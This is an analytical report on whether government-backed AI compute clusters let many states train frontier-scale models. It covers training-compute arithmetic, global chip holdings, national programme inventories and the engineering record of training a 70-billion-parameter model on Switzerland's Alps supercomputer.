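# Whether national AI compute buildouts spread frontier-scale training capacity to many states

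## What frontier-scale training takes and what is disputed

A growing number of governments buy, fund or host large clusters of the specialised chips used to train AI models, under names such as "sovereign AI" or "national compute". A single cluster may hold from a few thousand to several tens of thousands of chips. The leading AI developers, most of them American or Chinese companies, use far more. Some analysts expect the national clusters to let many more states train models close to the best in the world. Others expect them to be used mostly for research and for running models trained by others, while the best models are trained on ever larger clusters elsewhere. The answer matters to governments that try to steer AI development by controlling chips, and to the parties to any treaty that depends on knowing who can train which models.

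### Chips and the stages of training

An AI accelerator is a chip built to multiply large tables of numbers, doing many thousands of calculations in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Analysts commonly compare chips by converting their computing power into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100. They count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

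A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model reads trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts each next one. After every batch, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. In post-training, which follows, developers show this base model examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks whose answers a program can score, then reinforce the successful attempts. Inference is using the trained model to answer requests.

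In ordinary pretraining, all the accelerators exchange results at every step before the next step begins, so they need to share one very fast network. In inference, user requests are independent of one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that operators can spread inference more efficiently over many smaller sites. A country could therefore own enough chips to serve millions of chatbot users without being able to train the model they use.

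### Two ways to count training compute

Analysts work out training compute, the total number of operations that go into a model, either from the machines or from the model. From the machines, the formula is

C = N × H × U × T

where N is the number of accelerators, H the peak speed of each in operations per second, U the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the job achieves) and T the running time in seconds. The European Commission (2025) offers developers this formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. It requires no knowledge of the model's design, and a cloud provider could help an outsider check the inputs.

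From the model, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. (Inference needs only the first part, which is why generating a token costs about a third of training on one.) The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. If a model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them on any one token, training it takes about a tenth of the compute that an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model would need for the same text.

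Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, can be used to check the two methods against each other. Its 405 billion parameters and roughly 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues report a finer count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the extra computation for long texts, a difference of about 6 per cent. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 68 days to perform the smaller number of operations. Large runs usually last two to four months, so this is a plausible length. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs.

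Neither formula specifies which compute to count. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate a hundred attempts for every ten that prove useful, and counting only the tokens kept for training leaves out the compute used on the rest. The European Commission wants developers to include the compute used for synthetic data that they generate and then discard, but lets them leave out exploratory research and failed experiments.

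### What one chip delivers in 90 days

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, for years the standard format for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, over 90 days or 7.776 million seconds, it delivers

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Nvidia's specification lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. That figure assumes "sparsity", meaning that half the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page for users of a German university cluster, shows that the speed halves without it. Multiplying the number of chips in a national cluster by Nvidia's listed figure therefore gives twice the cluster's real capacity.

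Utilisation is the least certain term in the calculation. Typical values for large runs are between 30 and 50 per cent, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of training runs. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20 to 60 per cent. Over the 90 days, the chip delivers 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 3.8 × 10²¹ at 50 per cent. The calculation also assumes that every chip works on the same job throughout. Hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, but good engineering limits the effect. Failures every three hours reduced the Llama 3 run's utilisation by only about 1 per cent.

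Arithmetic precision can change the figure more than any of these factors. A chip can process more numbers per second when each is stored in fewer bits. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the H100's peak speed and, at the same utilisation, raises its 90-day output to 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that 8-bit training was in wide use by September 2025. It also reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones, and that the company pretrained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4-bit format. That model scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 per cent for a matching model trained in 8 bits, though the 4-bit model's prediction error ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher.

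The 4-bit speed-up is smaller in practice than on the data sheet because parts of the network need higher precision. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared recipes on runs of up to a trillion tokens. When every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model was in 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. With the last 15 per cent of the network in 16 bits, training stayed stable and finished with an error less than 1.2 per cent above that of full 16-bit training. They also found that weak recipes often look better at first, which makes short trials a poor guide. The H100 does not get the 4-bit speed-up because its fastest format is 8-bit.

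The European Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A laboratory that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit operations can therefore report twice as many FLOP with the same chips. If a FLOP total is given without the precision, the number of chips used is uncertain by a factor of two.

### Where the frontier stands

The largest training run on public record is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, which also puts the run at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. Epoch AI worked from what it knew of the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's public statements, which it calls often vague. Its FLOP and H100-hour figures agree only roughly. At 40 per cent of 16-bit peak speed, 246 million H100-hours yield about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would take 57 per cent utilisation or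 some 8-bit computation, either of which is possible. The gap is within the margin of error, since even Epoch AI's best confidence grade allows for a factor of three in each direction.

The growth rate is better supported, since it comes from many models. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026). The 90 per cent interval is four to six times a year. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, recommended a figure of four to five times a year.

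Only informal estimates exist for the training compute of 2026 models. A commenter under *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes around 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for Anthropic's Mythos, and infers the model's size from the memory of the chips it probably runs on. Similar estimates go up to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This scale is plausible, since 200,000 H100-class chips running in 8 bits for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation would deliver 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But no disclosure supports the estimates, which describe what a company could have done with the hardware it probably had.

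If these guesses are right, the largest runs have fallen behind the trend. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would give roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. GPT-5 also fell short of an earlier trend. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models each took about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to keep that up, but OpenAI chose not to do this. A fair working figure for late 2026 is 10²⁷ FLOP, with the true value perhaps several times higher.

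The table below shows how many H100s, running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, would deliver the same compute as each of four training runs. The GPT-4 figure is an Epoch AI estimate, which Epoch grades as low-precision.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s in 16-bit | H100s in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 | 3,400 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,400 | 6,200 |
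| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | 81,000 |
| Informal estimate for 2026 | 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 163,000 |

These chips cover one successful run, and a developer needs many more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that SpaceXAI had the fewest of the five developers compared, about 615,000. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development. If the split was similar to 2024's, most of that half went to experiments rather than final training runs.

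### Four things a state might gain

"AI capability" covers several quite different abilities, and much of the argument about national clusters comes from running them together.

Running a trained model takes the least compute. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, more than enough to hold a model with 400 billion parameters at 8 bits each. Serving more users requires more chips.

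Adapting a model means training it further, for example on a national language or on legal texts. The second formula still applies, but with far fewer tokens. Training an ordinary 400-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or about a week on a hundred H100s. Heavy reinforcement learning takes much more compute.

Training a past-frontier model means pretraining from scratch with about as much compute as leading developers used some years earlier. On the figures above, about 7,000 H100s could match GPT-4's training compute within three months. A medium-sized national cluster has that many chips and could do this if they can all work on one job.

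Training at the current frontier means using about as much compute as the largest runs of the same year. Unlike a state's other uses for its chips, it requires more compute as those runs grow. A cluster of 10,000 H100s delivers 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits, a sixteenth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. At fivefold annual growth, a sixteenfold increase takes about 21 months, and a state that buys no more chips falls another year behind each year the trend continues. How far the resulting model trails in ability depends on this compute lag and on how quickly training methods improve.

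### The two positions

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the most direct case that capacity will spread. Kan and colleagues argue that access to the best American models depends on two companies and the US government, that licences for open-weight models are becoming stricter, and that a state can remove this dependence entirely only by pretraining a model at home and running it on its own chips. They expect that every major state will soon have to decide whether that is worth the money. This explains why states would want to train their own models, but the stronger part of the case is that they can afford to. South Korea's government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents for the first round of a national model competition with a total budget of about $350 million. Kan and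 colleagues think the results so far suggest that training a decent model from scratch may cost less than most people think.

The Tony Blair Institute, a London policy think tank, takes the other side. Its *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) argues that replicating frontier-scale capability is "neither feasible nor necessary for most countries". It advises governments to secure access to the best foreign models, keep enough domestic compute for critical services, and adapt open-weight models to local needs. Its main reason is scale. A state-of-the-art model now takes billions of dollars in compute, data and engineers, and the United States alone hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Fivefold annual growth makes the argument stronger than the paper presents it, because a state would have to pay repeatedly, and more each time. *A Blueprint for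 Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) accepts this argument for mid-sized states acting alone but argues that a group of them could reach the frontier by pooling their machines.

The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Kan and colleagues write about a decent model, and they call the Korean budget a rounding error next to American spending. Song and colleagues rule out the frontier for most states, but argue much less against training a good model a step or two behind it. Each argument also has a weakness. South Korea is home to two of the world's most important makers of AI memory chips and had several companies pretraining language models before ChatGPT existed, so its success would not show that Portugal or Kenya could do the same. A large American share of the world's compute does not by itself keep other states out, because a state's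 capacity depends on the absolute number of chips it can put on one job, and that number can rise while its share of the world total falls.

### Evidence that could settle it

With the first formula, accelerator counts give an upper limit on what a state could train, but they do not show whether anyone has come near it. That requires engineering records, which show whether a machine has ever run a single job across most of its chips for weeks, and allocation records, which list who received the GPU-hours. A cluster of 20,000 chips whose time is split among 500 research groups may be excellent for science but will never produce a large model. Contracts matter where a foreign company has leased the hardware, because chips on a country's soil add little to its capacity if someone else holds the right to use them.

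Reports on finished models are the most direct evidence. When a developer publishes a model's parameter and training token counts, the second formula gives the compute used, which can be compared with the largest runs of the same year. But these reports describe what states have already done, and the dispute is largely about the next few years. For that period, the useful evidence is statistical work on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, and experiments in training one model across several distant clusters. Lower compute requirements or distributed training could each allow states with less computing hardware to train frontier models. Comparisons of developers with similar hardware but unequal results help assess whether chips are the main obstacle.

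The claim that national clusters spread frontier-scale capacity holds in full only if several states outside the United States and China each pretrain models from scratch, more than once, on machines they control. Each run would need compute within perhaps a factor of five of that year's largest run. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, each of these runs would need at least 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 65,000 H100s running for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic and half as many in 8-bit.

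## How much compute national programmes hold

No international register lists which states have the tens of thousands of chips needed for a near-frontier training run. Analysts estimate each state's holdings from government announcements, chipmakers' accounts, customs records, building permits and satellite images. All of these sources are more useful for tracking the giant American sites than government-owned clusters.

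### What governments announce

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its main page, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, counted 185 projects as of June 2026. Of these, 59 per cent are infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 per cent are models and 9 per cent are datasets. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, about four-fifths of them infrastructure. The index now covers 67 countries, though two in five of them back only one project. India has the most projects, with 11.

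CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project only if it has a formal document, such as a law, a contract or a memorandum of understanding, and a material contribution from the state, such as money, land or reserved computing time. The project's chips must be in the country or, for shared programmes, in the region. CNAS set the minimum public contribution to an infrastructure project at only $2 million to avoid excluding poorer states. A University of Cape Town cluster with a grant of about $4.2 million therefore counts as one project, as does an Abu Dhabi government cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion. The number of projects is good evidence that many governments want computing power at home, but it is a poor measure of how much they have.

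Disclosed government investment is a better guide, and it is far more concentrated. Ten spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of it, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals are seriously flawed, as CNAS acknowledges, because they combine announced roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, which the underlying documents often do not distinguish.

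Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a large AI data centre, including chips and buildings, at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Colossus 2, the largest site by computing power, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 0.95 gigawatts, which implies a rough cost of $32,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $300 million buys about 9,000 H100-equivalents, and the 65,000 needed for a near-frontier run cost about $2.1 billion. A government buying a few thousand chips probably pays more per chip than a company buying a million. Most of the countries in the index have therefore not disclosed enough funding for a near-frontier cluster, even if they spent all of it on one machine.

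A large budget can overstate how much compute a programme holds. The Abu Dhabi cloud has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. That makes roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $320 million by the same conversion. About nine-tenths of the $3.54 billion budget must be for something else.

The index is more reliable on who supplies the hardware. Nvidia provides the GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a named foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. A change in American export policy could therefore delay or cancel much of what governments have announced.

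### Chips sold, and where they went

Another approach starts with sales records for all the chips that the main manufacturers ship. The manufacturers seldom publish unit numbers, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reconstructs them for Epoch AI, mostly from revenue. AMD, for example, reported more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024. The paper divides that sum among AMD's products, then divides each product's share by its estimated price, which was between $10,000 and $15,000 for the main chip of that year. For Google, which designs its own chips, the paper starts from the revenue of its supplier Broadcom. For Huawei, it relies entirely on other analysts' estimates, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025. The high end of Epoch AI's range for an individual chip is typically twice the low end.

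Manufacturers had sold a total of around 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if the delay is three months, and 12 million if it is six. The total sold had tripled during 2025, so that year's sales were about 13 million. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continues through 2026, manufacturers will sell about 33 million more that year, bringing the total to just over 50 million.

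Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. The remainder, a little under a quarter or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, includes the holdings of xAI, rental companies such as CoreWeave, other private buyers and every publicly owned cluster outside China. The data do not separate governments from these other owners, so they give only an upper limit on state holdings.

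AI developers can also use far more compute than they own. OpenAI was using roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (estimated range 1.25 to 2.2 million), of which it owns very little. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and a third such year would bring it to about 7 million. Spending in 2026 is consistent with that growth. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, three times its 2025 figure. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

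None of these figures assigns each chip to a country. In October 2026 Epoch AI began to estimate national shares from customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. China's share is thus twice as large by location as by ownership. Location and ownership are different measures, but because they differ so much for the second-largest holder, the figure for any small country should be treated with caution.

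Applying the remaining 18 per cent to the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 gives 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the working figure for the late-2026 frontier, needs about 163,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, so the rest of the world has enough chips for about twenty such runs at once. But American cloud companies own part of that stock, and many customers in dozens of countries share what is left. Few owners have enough chips in one place for such a run and want to train a model.

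### Permits and satellite images

Satellite images can show where chips are concentrated. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that most need large cooling units outdoors, and analysts can count the units and their fans from above. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from its size, adds up the capacities, and divides the total by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies to get the power of the computing equipment. It then divides that figure by the power each chip draws, including its share of the server's power, to get the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, the estimate from seven cooling towers was 210 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

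The method does not always work so well. Epoch AI once mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. It expects four out of five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Epoch AI often has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, and it cannot tell from photographs of a roof who is using the machines inside.

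The figures here come from Epoch AI, whose data is the best evidence available on the largest sites. The largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when xAI opened Colossus 1 in Memphis. By late November 2026, its successor, Colossus 2, had 1.11 million, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 1.02 million. The computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months, but its electrical power only every ten, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A state that bought 10,000 H100s in September 2024 had a tenth as much computing power as the largest site at the time, but the same chips now have less than a hundredth as much as today's largest.

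The method can barely detect clusters of that size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips, so 10,000 H100s need about 14 megawatts. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database average over 150 megawatts of computing equipment each. They hold an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 per cent), and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) drew on a wider set of more than 500 systems, which covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. It concluded that Britain, Germany and Japan, once major supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles.

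A few very large sites are outside the United States and China. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia ranks fifth in the world by power, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents by October 2026. Epoch AI names no user for the site. The Sines campus in Portugal had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, but the British company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. A count by territory would credit both clusters to their host states, though neither state has any evident right to train a model on them.

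### National programmes by stage

Chip counts can be hard to compare across programmes because a "chip" may contain more than one GPU. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two, so a government that announces 10,000 GB200s may mean 10,000 GPUs or 20,000. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts each GPU separately, so one of Nvidia's large racks counts as 72. Companies often announce a data centre's electrical power without mentioning chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, lists such announcements by country.

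The table below compares examples from these inventories in H100-equivalents. The figures for announced sites are based on an assumed 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, OpenAI's ratio at the end of 2025.

| State | Hardware | Stage | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi government cloud, over 4,000 Blackwell chips | Running | about 10,000 |
| South Korea | Chips the government rented for the first round of its model competition | Rented | about 3,000 |
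| South Korea | SK Telecom's training cluster, 1,536 H200s | Running | about 1,500 |
| Poland | Helios supercomputer, 440 GH200s and 24 H100s | Running | about 460 |
| France | Extension of the Adastra supercomputer, 112 AMD chips | Running | about 110 |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate campus, first phase | Under construction, due December 2026 | 250,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | Announced | 4.5 million |
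| India | 5 GW at three sites | Announced | 4.5 million |
| South Korea | 4 GW at two sites | Announced | 3.6 million |
| Canada | 3.6 GW at two sites | Announced | 3.2 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW at three sites | Announced | 3.2 million |

Some public machines are larger than those in the table's first rows. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s. But the announced sites are more than a hundred times the size of anything a government in the table is known to be running for itself. Together with Brazil's 2.5 gigawatts, they come to almost 24 gigawatts, or some 21 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.

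Announcements this large are weak evidence of how much compute these countries will hold. Europe 2031 itself forecasts a higher risk of failure for multi-gigawatt projects there than for those in the United States or Europe. Any that go ahead will take years to build, and many are commercial projects whose customers may be foreign. The Stargate campus, by far the largest entry under construction, is for OpenAI's use.

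The European Union's plans are smaller and more clearly public. Its "AI Factories" are publicly funded supercomputers with support services for companies and researchers. One of them, 1HealthAI in north-western Spain, has a $97 million budget and is still in development, with no chips specified. In April 2025 the European Commission set out plans for up to five much larger "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, four times as many as JUPITER.

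### What a cluster could train in 90 days

The next table compares what H100 clusters of four sizes could compute in 90 days, at 40 per cent utilisation, with a frontier training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| H100-class chips | 16-bit (FLOP) | 8-bit (FLOP) | Share of a 10²⁷ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5–3% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 3–6% |
| 25,000 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 8–15% |
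| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 31–62% |

A state with 25,000 chips, roughly as many as JUPITER has, could train a model with twice the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, even in 16-bit arithmetic. Only the largest cluster in the table comes within a factor of five of the frontier, and it would no longer do so if the biggest training runs of 2026 used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the long-run trend implies.

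A European gigafactory with newer chips would do better than the last row suggests. With 100,000 Blackwells, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents, it could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days of 8-bit training, enough to match the working estimate for the frontier today. If it opened two years from now and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would be 25 times bigger, and it could supply about 6 per cent of the compute for one. At that growth rate, each year of delay would cut its share fivefold, so doubling the number of chips would not make up for it.

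These figures are all upper limits, calculated as if every chip worked on one job for the full 90 days and the job succeeded the first time. If researchers in other fields use half the machine, the limit falls by half, and trial runs reduce it further. H100-equivalents also overstate the performance of some hardware, because they compare rated speeds, and chips with the same rated speed can perform quite differently in practice.

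A state can put more compute into a model by training it for longer, but not enough to catch up with the frontier. A cluster of 10,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would need four years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

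## Whether national clusters can run one large training job

The calculations above assume that every chip in a cluster works on the same model for 90 days. Whether this is realistic depends on the network between the chips and on the engineers who run the cluster. Published records of training runs are the best evidence, and one of the fullest for a public machine comes from Switzerland, where engineers trained a language model for about three months on up to 38 per cent of a national supercomputer's main chips. They got roughly a fifth of the compute that the chip count suggests.

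### How developers split a model across chips

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Training needs several times that, because the chips must also store gradients (the corrections to each parameter) and other working data. Each chip in the German supercomputer JUPITER has 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. Developers therefore divide a large model among many chips, then run many copies of it at once to process trillions of tokens in a reasonable time.

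Tensor parallelism splits the work of each layer of the network across several chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's output, and the chips must combine these parts before the next layer can start. They do this many times in every training step, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a node, a server whose four or eight chips have very fast direct links.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive blocks of layers to different chips. Each chip passes its output to the next and later receives gradients back. The chips exchange messages less often, but later chips sit idle until work reaches them.

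Data parallelism runs copies of the whole model on different text. At the end of each step, the copies average their gradients over the network and make the same update, so they stay identical. Mixture-of-experts models often add expert parallelism, which sends each token to the chips holding the parts of the model that will process it, then sends the results back.

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of the messages chips exchange when training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with each copy split across 32 chips. A tensor-parallel message is 34 megabytes and a pipeline message is 134 megabytes. Each chip also exchanges 4.4 gigabytes of gradients with the other copies of the model, its share of the 140-gigabyte total. Sending those gradients once takes about 0.18 seconds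 over a connection of 200 gigabits per second, typical of Europe's newer public machines, and would take 35 seconds over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second.

Raffi and colleagues also found that, for most ways of splitting a model, communication took between 30 and more than 70 per cent of the running time once a job on a supercomputer spread beyond one node. Those shares are probably too high for real training, because their benchmark sends real messages but replaces the calculations with pauses based on the chips' theoretical speed. In their comparison on one node, an actual training program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark.

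All copies of the model must finish a step before they can average their gradients, so the slowest chip sets the pace. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account by the Korean company Lablup of running a training cluster, cites a study by Wu and colleagues of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs. Slow components affected 59 per cent of those jobs and delayed them by an average of 35 per cent. A chip that fails outright normally stops the whole job, and every chip then returns to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

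Failures become frequent in a large cluster even when each part is reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, considers network links that each last five years on average. In a job with 4,096 such links, one would fail about every 11 hours, not counting faults in the chips, memory and software.

### The record of the Alps machine

Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with a conventional processor. The chips are in 2,688 nodes of four, connected by the American manufacturer HPE's Slingshot-11 network. In 2025 Swiss universities used 2,048 to 4,096 of the chips at a time to train the larger of their two Apertus models, which has 70 billion parameters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes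 the engineering work.

On 4,096 chips, the job processed about 3 million tokens per second, or about 723 per chip. The engineers also timed the same amount of work on different numbers of chips, a test known as strong scaling. Going from 32 chips to 4,096, which is 128 times as many, made training about 102 times as fast, an efficiency of 80 per cent. That is a good result, because adding chips reduces the computation each chip does per step but not the size of the gradients it must exchange.

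At 6 operations per parameter per token, 723 tokens per second comes to 3.0 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a utilisation of 31 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak. At that pace, training on the model's 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days. But Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report on the models, put the realistic time at about 90 days, including overheads. Averaged over 90 days, utilisation is about 20 per cent, half the figure used in the calculations above.

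By those calculations, all 10,752 chips would perform 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The actual run used 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, about half the gap comes from using fewer chips and the rest from getting less computation from each.

### What went wrong on Alps

Early runs were erratic, with large swings in speed and frequent restarts. One cause was that the communication library libfabric sent certain read requests in the network's default traffic class, where they queued whenever the network was congested. The network, Slingshot, can carry traffic in separate classes so that small, urgent messages do not wait behind bulk data. The engineers traced the problem with the manufacturers' help and changed libfabric to use the right class. They also found that mismatched versions of libfabric and a related plug-in made communication unstable, and settled on one tested combination.

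Other faults were in the operating system and Nvidia's driver, the software that controls the GPUs. A timing error in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, frequently crashed nodes during long jobs. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest kernel approved for Alps still had the error, so the engineers put the fix in the driver instead. A driver feature that automatically moved data into GPU memory also overloaded some processor cores, and the engineers turned it off until Nvidia fixed it.

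The GH200's shared memory also let Linux keep copies of recently read files in GPU memory, and Linux failed to clear them when a training job needed the space. The engineers deleted these copies before each job and accepted a node only if at least 90 per cent of its GPU memory was free. The copies still built up again during long runs until a later driver update fixed the problem.

Storage was the largest remaining source of uneven speed. Other scientists were also using Alps, and their jobs slowed the file system that held the training data. The engineers moved the data to flash storage and left the checkpoints, which are large files written in sequence, on hard disks. Because failures occurred every few hours, they saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed.

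The machine's managers also had to give the job a dedicated group of nodes, with spares, and raise the time limit for a single job to 48 hours. Even so, a storm interrupted the lake-water cooling, and other projects sometimes had priority. Coles and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose academic machine can train a large model, but only with sustained work by specialists in every layer of the system. Four of the paper's authors work for Nvidia or HPE, so the paper is partly evidence of what a state can do when its suppliers cooperate closely.

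### How other systems compare

The table gives the number of chips on one network, the connection speed per chip and the largest job in the records discussed here. A dash means those records give no figure.

| System | Chips on one network | Network, speed per chip | Largest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 GH200s | InfiniBand, 200 Gbit/s | 20,480 chips in a speed test; 1,536 in a full training run |
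| LUMI, Finland | 11,912 AMD MI250Xs | Slingshot-11, 200 Gbit/s | 4,096 chips in a speed test |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200s | Slingshot-11, 200 Gbit/s | 4,096 chips in a full training run |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 GH200s | Slingshot | — |
| Industrial AI Cloud, Germany | — | InfiniBand, 400 Gbit/s | 512 B200s in a full training run |
| Solar Open cluster, South Korea | 504 B200s | InfiniBand, 400 Gbit/s | 480 chips in a full training run |

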